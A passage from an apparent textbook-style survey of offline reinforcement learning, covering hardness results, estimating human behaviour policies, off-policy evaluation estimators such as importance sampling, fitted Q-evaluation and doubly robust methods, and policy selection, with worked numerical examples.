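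The construction has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. From an ordinary state, one action leads to the next special state and the other to the next ordinary state on the same track. From a special state, both actions lead to the next special state. The log contains both actions from every ordinary state in equal numbers, but no transitions that start in a special state. Its rewards are zero until the last step, where each is +1 or −1 with an average of r₀.

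The feature vector of a special state is the sum of the ordinary states' vectors for the first action, divided by √m. Those m state-action pairs all have the same value v, so linearity gives the special state a value of mv/√m, or √m times v. One step earlier, taking the first action in an ordinary state has this larger value, and the special state at that step has a value √m times larger again. Over the whole task, r₀ grows to r₀ · m^(T/2). The special states carry rewards that make these values correct, but the logged data omits those rewards.

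A policy that starts in the first special state is worth 0 if r₀ is 0 and 1 if r₀ is m^(−T/2). An algorithm can tell these cases apart only by detecting whether the last rewards average slightly more than 0, which takes on the order of m^T samples. With 8 features and 10 steps, the nonzero average is about 0.001, and detecting it takes on the order of a million transitions. With 20 steps, it takes on the order of a trillion.

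Here state shift ruins the value estimate itself. The special states occur in the log as next states but never as states from which a transition starts, so their values enter the targets without any data to correct them. A log of whole episodes would not have this gap, because it would also record what happens after each special state. Wang and colleagues do prove another exponential bound for data from a single policy, but under a weaker assumption about the features. They also show that either completeness or a small enough shift at every step removes the difficulty.

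K is infinite in this construction, so it leaves open whether a bounded K and realisability are together enough. Chen and Jiang conjectured that they are not, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their example, K is at most 16 and there are only two candidate Q-functions, one of them correct for every policy, but any algorithm still needs a number of transitions that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

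In the example, the only real decision is whether to take a known payoff or move into a hidden subset of a large pool of states. In one version, half the pool belongs to the subset, and states in the subset lead to a reward with probability 1/4. In the other, a quarter belongs, and the probability is 1/2. The log samples the whole pool evenly, so in both versions an eighth of the transitions from the pool lead to the reward. The remaining states don't distinguish the versions either, since in both, three eighths of the transitions go from these states to an outcome whose reward the log omits. Yet the known payoff is the better choice in the first version and the worse one in the second. To tell the versions apart, an algorithm has to learn which states belong to the subset and where they lead, but when the pool is large, the same state rarely appears twice in the log.

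The difficulty here comes from data on states that no policy can reach, which obscure the evidence about reachable states. A second theorem covers logs generated by actual policies, where the number of transitions needed can be polynomial in the number of states or exponential in K or in 1/(1 − γ). Both theorems describe worst cases and depend on randomness in the environment. If each action always has the same result, a bounded K and realisability are enough.

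### Coverage in human logs

K is seldom small for human logs, because any option that people never choose makes it infinite. The logs do cover people's own policy and similar ones, so a guarantee based on one covered policy can support some improvement on their behaviour, but probably not a radically different strategy. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argue that the quality of the recorded behaviour effectively limits how far classical offline RL can improve. They describe compounding errors in rare or absent states as a continuing practical bottleneck.

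Data from skilled operators also covers a narrower range of states. An experienced operator seldom drops an object, so the recordings contain few fumbles and few recoveries. The learned policy will make mistakes that the operator would not have made, and the demonstrations that would help most, those showing how to recover, are scarce. It is also hard to tell from the log how serious this problem is, because how much harm a wrong action does depends on what happens after it, and the operators rarely took wrong actions.

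Less experienced operators probably fumble and recover more often, so their recordings may improve coverage even while lowering the average quality of the behaviour.

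## Estimating the behaviour policy from human records

A method that needs to know how likely the people in a log were to take each action must fit a model to the log. This model is the estimated behaviour policy, μ̂(a|s). Off-policy evaluation divides by μ̂ in every importance ratio. Other methods penalise the learned policy π for diverging from μ̂, draw candidate actions from μ̂ for the Q-function to rank, or start π as a copy of μ̂.

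A model that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another. A KL penalty uses log μ̂(a|s) at the actions that π proposes, which may be actions nobody took, so the model has to be accurate about which actions people don't take. A model used to generate candidate actions doesn't need to compute probabilities, but its samples should be actions people took, because the Q-function may overrate others. A model used as a starting point for a new policy may only need to identify common actions. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) builds clinical policies from the treatments that μ̂ rates most frequent in each patient state, and varies how many treatments to consider.

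Importance ratios are the least forgiving use. Suppose someone wants the value of always choosing B in the log of 1,000 decisions. The ratio is 0 for every A and C and 1/μ̂(B) for every B, and 57 of the B choices succeeded, so the estimate is

(57 / 1,000) × 1/μ̂(B)

The observed frequency of B, 0.095, gives an estimated success rate of 0.60. A model that gives B a probability of 0.05, only 0.045 lower, yields 1.14, which is impossible for a success rate. An error of the same size on A, 0.945 instead of 0.90, would move A's estimate only from 0.50 to 0.48. In longer records the ratios multiply, so five errors like the one on B would make a record's weight about 25 times too large (1.9⁵).

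### Maximum likelihood

The usual way to fit μ̂ is to choose the model under which the logged actions are most probable. Given the states, that probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each logged action. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the fit is

μ̂ = argmax over m of (1/N) Σ log m(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where m ranges over the candidate models and N is the number of decisions. Wei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling*, describe this as common practice in offline RL.

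If the log contains only a few distinct states, the solution is simple. Let n(s) be the number of visits to state s and n(s, a) the number of times people chose a there. The task is to maximise Σ n(s, a) log pₐ over probabilities pₐ that sum to 1. At the maximum, n(s, a)/pₐ must be the same for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would raise the sum. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

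μ̂(a|s) = n(s, a) / n(s)

For more flexible models it helps to know what the loss measures. With enough data, the average negative log-likelihood approaches

H(μ) + KL(μ ‖ μ̂)

H(μ) is the entropy of people's choices, the part of their behaviour that cannot be predicted from the state. The KL term is zero only when μ̂ equals μ. Because it averages over actions people took, it is large when μ̂ gives a common action almost no probability, but rises only a little when μ̂ spreads some probability over actions nobody took. This is a drawback when μ̂ is used to identify which actions the data cover.

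The loss is also insensitive to errors that badly distort an importance ratio. Lowering the estimated probability of B from 0.095 to 0.05 and adding the difference to A's raises the loss on the 1,000 decisions only from 0.345 to 0.362. Classification accuracy does not change, because both models predict A every time and are right 900 times.

### Counts, neighbours and classifiers

Counting fails when states rarely repeat. If a patient's state consists of many measurements, almost every state s appears only once in the records (n(s) = 1), so the count estimate gives probability 1 to whatever the doctor did. A nearest-neighbour model finds the k most similar recorded states and counts the actions taken in them. Its similarity measure must reflect what people respond to, and it still gives probability zero to any action not taken in those k states.

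A classifier, such as logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network, pools data from the whole log to estimate the probability of each action. This approach remains common in medicine. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses one classifier that imitates clinicians both as a baseline policy and as the denominator of the importance ratios. A large network can become overconfident because it can raise the likelihood of its training data by pushing the probability of every logged action towards 1, even where doctors disagree.

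### One Gaussian for two habits

A robot's commands are continuous, and the simplest model for them is a Gaussian whose mean depends on the state. Its log-density falls with the squared distance from the mean, so maximum likelihood puts the mean at the average of the logged actions.

Suppose an obstacle stands between the gripper and the can. Half the operators steer left, at about −1, and half steer right, at about +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.0, so its most likely action is straight ahead into the obstacle, which no operator chose. The fitted density is 0.40 at 0 and 0.24 at −1 and +1, where the true density is 2.0. If 70 per cent of operators went right, the mean would move to 0.4, which no operator chose either.

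A penalty based on this μ̂ would pull the learned policy towards the collision. Levine and colleagues warn that such a penalty may fail to keep the policy away from unsupported actions. In *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that an algorithm can also make the opposite error and mistake a real habit for an unsupported action. In the obstacle example, the importance ratio for steering left would be about eight times too large.

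A mixture of several Gaussians can represent both habits. In *Learning on One Mode*, Wang, Jin and Montana (2024) use a mixture to identify the separate habits in a log, then learn from the habit with the best expected return. But mixtures can fail when the dataset is small and the actions have many dimensions. *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason for a competing method's weak results on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks.

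### Actions with several parts

Another way to represent several habits is to divide each dimension of the action into bins and train a classifier on the bins. This can fail when the classifier predicts each dimension separately, as Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) show in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*. In their simulated claw machine, an action is a pair of horizontal and vertical coordinates in a picture, and it succeeds if that point lies on a toy. The classifier sometimes combined the horizontal coordinate of one toy with the vertical coordinate of another, so some samples missed every toy.

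If half the operators went left and raised the arm while the other half went right and lowered it, a model that predicts direction and arm movement separately would give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. Half of its samples would then be combinations nobody used.

An autoregressive model avoids this by predicting the parts in order, each conditioned on the ones before it:

μ̂(a₁, a₂|s) = μ̂(a₁|s) · μ̂(a₂|s, a₁)

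Given "left", the second factor puts all its probability on "raise". The factorisation follows from the chain rule of probability, so it involves no approximation itself, and the model still assigns a probability to any complete action. It suits actions that are naturally sequences, such as the words of a reply, or an order in a strategy game that names a unit, a command and a target.

Pearce and colleagues also describe grouping whole actions into K clusters and classifying among them, which keeps the parts of each action together. A small K may leave out important actions, while a large K makes learning difficult. The clusters come from the entire log, so some may make no sense in the current state.

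### Generative models

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a hidden variable z, which might come to encode "left" or "right". It draws z from a simple distribution p(z) and decodes it into an action. The probability of an action is an average over all values of z, which is usually too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

log μ̂(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|s, z)] − KL(q(z|s, a) ‖ p(z))

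q is a second network's estimate of which z produced the action, and E is the average over q. The first term favours accurate reconstruction of the logged action, and the second keeps q close to p(z). The bound is loose wherever q is a poor estimate, so its error can be larger for some actions than for others. Wei and colleagues argue that errors in μ̂ also accumulate in the Q-function through bootstrapping, and they add another network to correct the VAE's output. They report more accurate models on several benchmarks.

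A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Its network learns by predicting the noise that the training procedure has mixed into logged actions. A flow model learns a velocity field v that carries noise continuously to an action. The path can also run backwards from an action a to the noise z it came from, which gives a formula for the density:

log μ̂(a|s) = log p₀(z) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(a_u; s, u) du

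Here p₀ is the density of the noise, a_u is the point on the path at time u, and the integral measures how much the flow spreads neighbouring points apart along the path.

In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) compared these models on an artificial behaviour policy with four clusters of two-dimensional actions. The single Gaussian peaked in the empty space between the clusters. The VAE found all four clusters but produced a noticeable number of samples outside them. A diffusion model with 50 steps sampled well, but its bound on the density barely separated the clusters. Its samples were worse with 10 steps. Only the flow model did well at both sampling and density estimation.

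So a diffusion model may generate good candidate actions but give poor density estimates for the denominator of an importance weight. The flow model's advantage is less certain on human logs, where nobody knows the true density and actions often have many more than two dimensions. Its densities also require numerical integration. *MIFLOW* (2026), which uses a flow model of recent actions in online learning, describes the resulting log-densities as approximate.

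Even plausible samples can misrepresent how often people took each action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion models on a task in which a robot rotates a T-shaped block by 180 degrees, clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained both directions equally often. On average, a trained model used its more frequent direction in 97.6 per cent of attempts, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. Estimating probabilities from such samples would give the less frequent direction 0.024 instead of 0.5, making its importance ratio about 21 times too large.

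The collapse appears to come from training, because a denoiser computed directly from the demonstrations, without a learned network, produced both directions about equally often. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to pairing actions with noise at random, which gives the network similar noisy inputs with conflicting targets. When they paired each action with nearby noise instead, the share of the neglected habit rose 6- to 15-fold on three tasks with two habits.

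A model used only as a policy may not need to reproduce people's habits. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models with ordinary regression on 28 robot benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Regression did about as well on most of them and fell behind mainly on tasks that demand high precision. Replacing a flow model's random samples with their average lowered success only from 0.97 to 0.95 on the T-shaped block and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. Averaging should have lowered success much more if the model had learned two distinct habits.

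But Pan and colleagues sampled from trained models, and their samples for the T-shaped block all went to one side. A collapsed model would produce the same pattern even if the demonstrators used both sides. Their result is good evidence that control can succeed without an accurate μ̂, but it does not show that an inaccurate μ̂ is safe to use as the denominator in importance weights.

### Several people in one log

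When several people contribute to a log, the behaviour policy is a mixture of their individual policies. Each person's weight in a state is their share of the visits to it, so a clumsy operator has more weight in states that follow a mistake. A single model fitted to the pooled log estimates this mixture correctly in each state, but the probabilities it gives for whole records can still be badly wrong.

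Suppose two doctors treat equal numbers of similar patients, with five decisions per patient. One always gives drug A and the other always gives drug B. A model that uses only the patient's state assigns each drug a probability of 0.5 at every step. When this model is used to evaluate a policy that always gives A, each all-A record gets a weight of 2⁵ = 32. Half the records are all-A, so the average weight is 16 when it should be 1, and the estimated return is 16 times too high. If the model also uses the previous action, it assigns A a probability of 0.5 at the first step of an all-A record and 1 afterwards. Each all-A record then gets a weight of 2, and the average weight is 1.

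Conditioning on the doctor's identity would fail here because the second doctor never gives A. That doctor's records would all get weight zero, and the average weight would drop to 0.5. Conditioning on identity helps only if each person sometimes does what the new policy would do and the log has enough decisions from each of them.

Work on conditioning on skill is at an early stage. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) presents a framework for managing chronic disease that infers a capability score for each clinician from their patients' outcomes and uses it in offline RL training. Without deployment, it is unknown how quickly the scores would settle with a realistic number of patients per clinician.

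The best way to model a mixed group again depends on how the model will be used. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) treats uneven proportions of behaviours in a log as a problem because a cloned policy tends to underperform on the rare ones. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) models each human action as an intended action plus an error and tries to recover the intention. Both corrections make sense for a starting policy, but an importance ratio must be based on the original proportions, including mistakes, because those produced the log.

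### History and missing information

As the example of the two doctors shows, μ̂ may need to condition on more than the current state. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, fit μ̂ by maximum likelihood on the last k states and actions. They prove that, for ordinary importance sampling, a longer history lowers the variance of the evaluation in large samples but increases its bias in small ones. This holds even if the behaviour policy uses only the current state. A related result is that an estimated μ̂ can give better evaluations than the true μ. People react to the past, so leaving out history when fitting μ̂ to human logs can add an error that this theory does not cover.

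History can also stand in for information that the log omits. An earlier prescription, for example, may reflect something the doctor saw but never recorded. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, learns history-dependent policies for this reason, and warns that hidden influences can also create misleading correlations. In airline records, prices and sales both rise during holidays, so an algorithm may infer that raising prices increases sales. An estimated policy μ̂ could predict those prices accurately from the recorded data without correcting this error, because the log lacks the reason for people's decisions.

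### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when the model gives an action a probability of 0.1, people take that action about a tenth of the time. In robotics, calibration can also mean how well a policy's confidence matches its success rate, which is unrelated to how often people chose an action. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a calibrated robot policy that reports 80 per cent confidence completes its task 80 per cent of the time.

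Importance ratios require estimated action probabilities that are correct in each state, not just ones that match overall frequencies. If doctors always give a drug to one half of their patients and never to the other half, a model that assigns every patient a probability of 0.5 is calibrated but wrong about every patient.

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, argued for checking the estimated behaviour policy. They began with a simulated map on which an agent moves in one of four directions or stays put at each of 15 steps. It earns a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. Because they knew the true behaviour policy, they could fit nearest-neighbour models of varying quality and compare the resulting evaluations with one that used the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the probability of the logged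 action could shift the estimated value by over 50 per cent.

They then used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models predicted which of 25 dose combinations of two drugs the doctors gave. The table shows the average total variation distance between each model's probabilities and a reference distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. A higher severity score means a sicker patient.

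| Severity score | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| 5–9 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.269 |
| 10–13 | 0.210 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 14–23 | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 |

The neural network was slightly better than the other two classifiers for the least sick patients but the worst of the three for the sickest, who have fewer examples in the log. Some of its predictions were confident but wrong.

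However, the comparison may favour nearest neighbours because the reference was itself a nearest-neighbour estimate. Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities, so Raghu and colleagues estimated them by counting the treatments given in the 150 most similar states in held-out data. When measuring similarity, they gave double weight to measurements such as blood pressure and lactate. If doctors respond to differences that this similarity measure ignores, the reference is wrong, and another nearest-neighbour model could easily have the same error.

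A second test avoids the circularity. Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the return of the policy followed in the other, whose actual average return they could compute. With a random split, the mean squared error was 4.04 using the neural network and 2.48 using nearest neighbours. With a split that made the two groups' treatment differ more, the errors were 4.65 and 2.04, respectively. Nearest neighbours lost their advantage when the estimator combined importance ratios with a fitted Q-function, because the Q-function then dominated the result. The evidence for nearest neighbours is therefore strongest for evaluation by importance ratios alone, and it comes from one dataset and a comparison with one network.

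Later work has tried to correct the estimated probabilities or rely on them less. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) fitted calibrated classifiers to the logs of a language-model health coach, which covered only 23 sessions. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was still 0.157 for the choice of tool, compared with 0.050 for the choice of style. Human choices could be harder to model than the coach's. The method also multiplies the tool and style probabilities, which assumes that the two choices are independent given the recorded features.

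*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates the importance weights instead of μ̂. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) multiplies each reward by the new policy's probability of the logged action, then fits a smooth curve to these products as a function of μ̂. This avoids dividing by each small probability. In large samples, random estimation error in μ̂ has a negligible effect on the curve, provided the model of people's behaviour has the right form. A model that leaves out the doctor's habits or the patient's history does not have the right form, and a larger log does not fix this.

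## Estimating a new policy's value from the log

Before a new policy treats patients or steers a robot, someone has to estimate its return from the log alone. Off-policy evaluation makes this estimate from another policy's decisions. Some methods reweight the logged returns using importance ratios, some fit a Q-function, and some do both.

### Reweighting the logged returns

Ordinary importance sampling multiplies the return G of each record by the product w of its importance ratios, then averages over the n records:

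V̂ = (1/n) Σ wG, where w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

This estimate is unbiased if it uses the true μ and people sometimes take each action that π might take, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains.

For the policy "always C", each of the five C records in the log of 1,000 decisions has a weight of 1/0.005 = 200, and every other record has a weight of 0. Four of the five succeeded, so the estimate is 4 × 200/1,000 = 0.80, twice the true value of 0.40. The estimates would average 0.40 over many such logs, but their standard error is 0.28, compared with 0.075 for "always B".

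The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², roughly measures how many records an estimate rests on. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports it next to each estimate and flags low values. The effective sample size for "always C" is 5.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂ = Σ wG / Σ w

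This estimator is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows, and its variance is usually lower. The estimate can't fall outside the range of the observed returns. With ordinary importance sampling, the model that gave B a probability of 0.05 produced an impossible success rate of 1.14. With self-normalisation, the error in μ̂(B) cancels, and the estimate is 57/95 = 0.60. The estimate for "always C" is still 4/5.

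### Products of ratios over long records

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with states arranged in a circle. Suppose people move clockwise 60 per cent of the time, and the new policy moves anticlockwise 60 per cent of the time. Each clockwise step then has a ratio of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and each anticlockwise step 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

A typical record of 50 steps has 30 clockwise and 20 anticlockwise moves, which gives it a weight of 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 0.02. Yet the average weight over all possible records is 1, because a few rare records have enormous weights. The average squared weight is (7/6)⁵⁰, or about 2,200, so roughly 2,200 logged records provide as much information as one record from the new policy. With 100 steps, it takes about 5 million logged records. A log of ordinary size will probably contain none of the rare, heavily weighted records, and the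 estimate will then be too low if returns are positive.

Per-step importance sampling shortens the products. Later actions can't affect earlier rewards, so it weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ Σₜ γᵗ w₀:ₜ rₜ

Here w₀:ₜ is the product of the ratios from step 0 to step t. The estimator remains unbiased, but it offers no advantage in the drinks-can task, where the only reward comes at the end.

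The per-step version can even increase the variance. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) constructed a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.12 for ordinary importance sampling and 0.24 for the per-step version. The weighted rewards at different steps are correlated, and shortening the products can change those correlations in a way that raises the variance. They also prove that the per-step version never has higher variance if records with large weights also have large weighted rewards, which they expect when the new policy is close to optimal.

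### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids ratios. It is fitted Q-iteration with the maximum replaced by an average over the new policy's actions, so each pass fits Q(s, a) to the target

r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

The value estimate is the average of Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀, a) over the first states of the records. It needs no model of the people's behaviour, and its variance does not grow exponentially with the length of the record.

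The drawback is bias. The targets don't take a maximum, which would favour overrated actions, but π may already prefer those actions, and then the targets contain the same extrapolation error as in training. Jiang and Li (2015) argue in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this bias is hard to measure from the data, which makes the estimates hard to trust. Fitting can also fail outright, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that fitted Q-evaluation often diverged on policies trained with CQL.

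### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted Q-function and uses the importance ratios only to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from one-step problems to sequences by working backwards from the end of each record:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + γV_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here ρₜ is the importance ratio at step t, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions.

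This example evaluates "always B" using the true probability of 0.10 and a poor guess of 0.5 for B's value. The 95 B records contain 57 successes, compared with the 47.5 expected from the guess, so the estimate is 0.5 + 9.5/(1,000 × 0.10), or 0.595. Ordinary importance sampling gives 0.57, with a standard error of 0.075. The standard error here is smaller, at 0.050, because the ratios multiply the errors of the guess instead of the full rewards.

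"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is still correct if either the probability or the guess is wrong, but not both. If the probability is wrongly set to 0.05 but the guess is correct at 0.60, the correction is zero and the estimate is 0.60. If the guess is also wrong, at 0.5, the estimate is 0.69.

The ratios still multiply over long records. Jiang and Li show that even an exact Q-function removes only the variance due to random actions, leaving the variance due to random rewards and transitions. If the log contains no action that the new policy would take, the correction term is zero and the estimate is just the fitted model's prediction.

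All of these estimators also require that the policy does not depend on the records used to evaluate it. If an algorithm picks "always C" because four of the five C trials succeeded, evaluating that policy on the same trials gives 0.80 with every method described so far. A fresh log would give 0.40 on average. Holding back half of the log for evaluation avoids this bias but leaves only two or three C records in each half.

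### Counting visits instead of routes

Marginalised importance sampling asks how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there, regardless of the route:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ Σₜ γᵗ · [dₜ^π(sₜ, aₜ) / dₜ^μ(sₜ, aₜ)] · rₜ

On the circle, both policies visit all states equally often in the long run, so each weight is either 1.5 or 0.67 and the average squared weight is 1.17, however long the record is. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the visit ratio equals the product of the action-probability ratios, averaged over all routes to the same state and action. This averaging removes the variation between routes, but in short problems the variance can still be higher than with ordinary importance sampling.

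Visit ratios depend on how the environment responds, so they have to be estimated even when μ is known. Liu, Tang and colleagues use the fact that visits to a state must match the visits flowing into it. In the undiscounted case, the true ratio w(s) of state visits satisfies

E[(w(s) · π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − w(s′)) · f(s′)] = 0

for every test function f. They fit w by minimising the largest violation that any f in a chosen set can reveal. The result is biased if that set is too small or the model of w is wrong. The method also assumes that two routes to the same recorded state are interchangeable, which fails if the log omits something that distinguishes them.

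### Comparing the estimators

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall. The most consistent was MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation. MAGIC blends doubly robust and purely model-based estimates, and this version came within 10 per cent of the best estimator in 30 per cent of conditions, compared with 23.7 per cent for fitted Q-evaluation alone and 4.7 per cent for per-step, self-normalised importance sampling, the recommended form.

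This advice is hard to apply to human logs. Methods that combined ratios with a Q-function did substantially better than a Q-function alone when the recorded state left out relevant information, but they did worse when the behaviour policy was badly estimated. Both problems will often occur with a log of human decisions.

### Why an estimated behaviour policy can beat the true one

An estimated μ̂ can give a more accurate evaluation than the true μ. For "always B", the observed frequency of 0.095 gives (57/1,000)/0.095 = 0.60, which is correct, while the true probability of 0.10 gives (57/1,000)/0.10 = 0.57.

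At the true probability of 0.10, people would be expected to choose B 100 times, but by chance they chose it only 95 times. Dividing by 0.10 counts the five missing choices as failures, and dividing by the observed frequency corrects this. The exact match with 0.60 is luck, since B's success rate in the log could easily have been 0.55 or 0.65, but using the observed frequency generally makes the estimate more precise. Chance variation in how often people chose B accounts for about 57 per cent of the variance of the estimate that uses the true probability. Removing this variation reduces the standard error from 0.075 to about 0.049. For "always C" the two estimates agree because the observed frequency happens to equal the true probability.

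Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found the same effect in problems with many steps. In a small grid world, replacing the true probabilities with estimated ones lowered the mean squared error of ordinary, self-normalised and doubly robust estimators. The estimate had to come from the same records as the evaluation. Estimating μ from a separate dataset was worse than using the true μ, because a separate dataset has its own chance variation and cannot correct for the variation in the evaluation data. The learned policy, by contrast, should not depend on the evaluation data.

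Zhou and colleagues explain the paradox with an identity. In a one-step problem, let r̂(a) be the average logged reward for action a, and let μ̂ be the observed frequencies. Then

(1/n) Σ [π(a)/μ̂(a)] r = Σₐ π(a) r̂(a) + (1/n) Σ [π(a)/μ̂(a)] · [r − r̂(a)]

The right-hand side is a doubly robust estimator with r̂ as its Q-function, so estimating the behaviour policy adds the correction without fitting a Q-function. For "always B", the first term on the right is 0.60 and the second is zero.

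In longer problems, the benefit depends on the estimator and on how many past steps μ̂ takes into account. A longer history lowers the large-sample variance of both ordinary and per-step importance sampling. It also lowers the variance of the doubly robust estimator if the Q-function is wrong, but has no effect if the Q-function is correct, because there is nothing left to correct. For marginalised importance sampling, a longer history raises the variance, because a visit ratio that depends on the whole history is again the product of ratios. In small samples, a longer history adds bias to all these estimators.

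For ordinary importance sampling, the bound on the extra error from estimating μ is proportional to

(k + 1) · C²ᵀ / n^(3/2)

where k is the number of past steps, C the largest importance ratio, T the horizon and n the number of records. In the circle example, C = 1.5 and T = 50 make C²ᵀ about 4 × 10¹⁷. The bound is a worst case, but it offers no reassurance for a long task with a few thousand records. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar cost in a five-step problem. With small and medium samples, only the μ̂ that ignored history beat the true μ.

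### Do these results apply to human records?

Zhou and colleagues assume that the true μ depends only on the current state and that the model class for μ̂ contains μ. Neither assumption is likely to hold for people, and the example of the two doctors showed how large the error can be when μ̂ ignores history that people respond to.

Zhou and colleagues relax the second assumption for flexible models whose approximation error shrinks fast enough as the log grows, but their result does not help when a doctor acted on information that nobody recorded. Hanna and colleagues leave open what happens when the true policy lies outside the model class.

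The coverage assumption is also doubtful. It requires every model in the class to give each action at least some fixed probability, and it caps the importance ratios at C. The assumption fails when doctors never give a treatment to a certain kind of patient. The theory also assumes that the records are independent, but 300 demonstrations from six operators reflect only six people's habits.

The paradox is therefore less reassuring for human logs than it first appears. It shows that chance variation in the action counts is worth correcting, but a wrong model of people's behaviour can do much more damage than that variation. The true μ is unavailable for human decisions, so the practical lesson is to fit μ̂ to the records being evaluated, without overfitting them.

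It is difficult to choose the network for μ̂ and when to stop training it. On the simulated hopping robot, a smaller network gave value estimates with about 25 per cent less mean squared error than the network with the best validation loss. As training went on, μ̂ gave higher probabilities to the logged actions, so the importance weights shrank and the value estimate moved from too high to too low. Hanna and colleagues looked for a better stopping rule than validation loss but did not find one.

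### Choosing a policy without running it

An offline RL project produces many candidate policies, from different algorithms, settings and stages of training, and the choice between them matters a great deal. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers 114 datasets, reports that the choice of hyperparameters can change which algorithm performs best. Researchers often choose a policy by running the candidates in a simulator.

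Training on one part of the log, evaluating the candidates on the rest and keeping the one with the highest estimate repeats the error that made C look best. It picks the maximum of many noisy estimates, this time for whole policies. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single split can also be misleading if good outcomes are rare, because one half may contain hardly any.

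One way to choose an algorithm and its settings is to split the log in half at random five times, each time training every combination on one half and evaluating it on the other. The combination with the best average score is then retrained on the whole log. On human demonstrations of a difficult task for two robot arms, the resulting policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary cross-validation and 74 per cent for the optimal choice. On an easier task, all the selection methods produced success rates between 65 and 73 per cent, so the choice of method mattered much less.

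Ordinary cross-validation works poorly with self-normalised importance sampling when the validation sets are small. If a set contains only one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return, whichever policy is being evaluated. Repeatedly splitting the full dataset into two halves keeps the validation sets large, but it doesn't give a trustworthy value for the final policy, because that policy is retrained on all the data and none is left to evaluate it.

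Fitted Q-evaluation has its own hyperparameters, so someone must also choose between evaluators. A natural score, the squared temporal-difference error (the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target), can favour a worse candidate. Its average equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, and that variance depends on the candidate. For example, when the gripper closes on the can, the next state is worth 0.86 or 0.50, so the correct Q-function has an average squared error of about 0.02 on this step, while a function that values everything at zero has an error of zero.

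Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoid squaring the errors, so that random errors in the next state cancel in the average. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, multiplies each candidate's error by the values of every candidate in turn, averages the products over the log, and chooses the candidate whose worst average is closest to zero. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply by the differences between candidates instead, which lets them prove guarantees even when the candidates are nearly identical.

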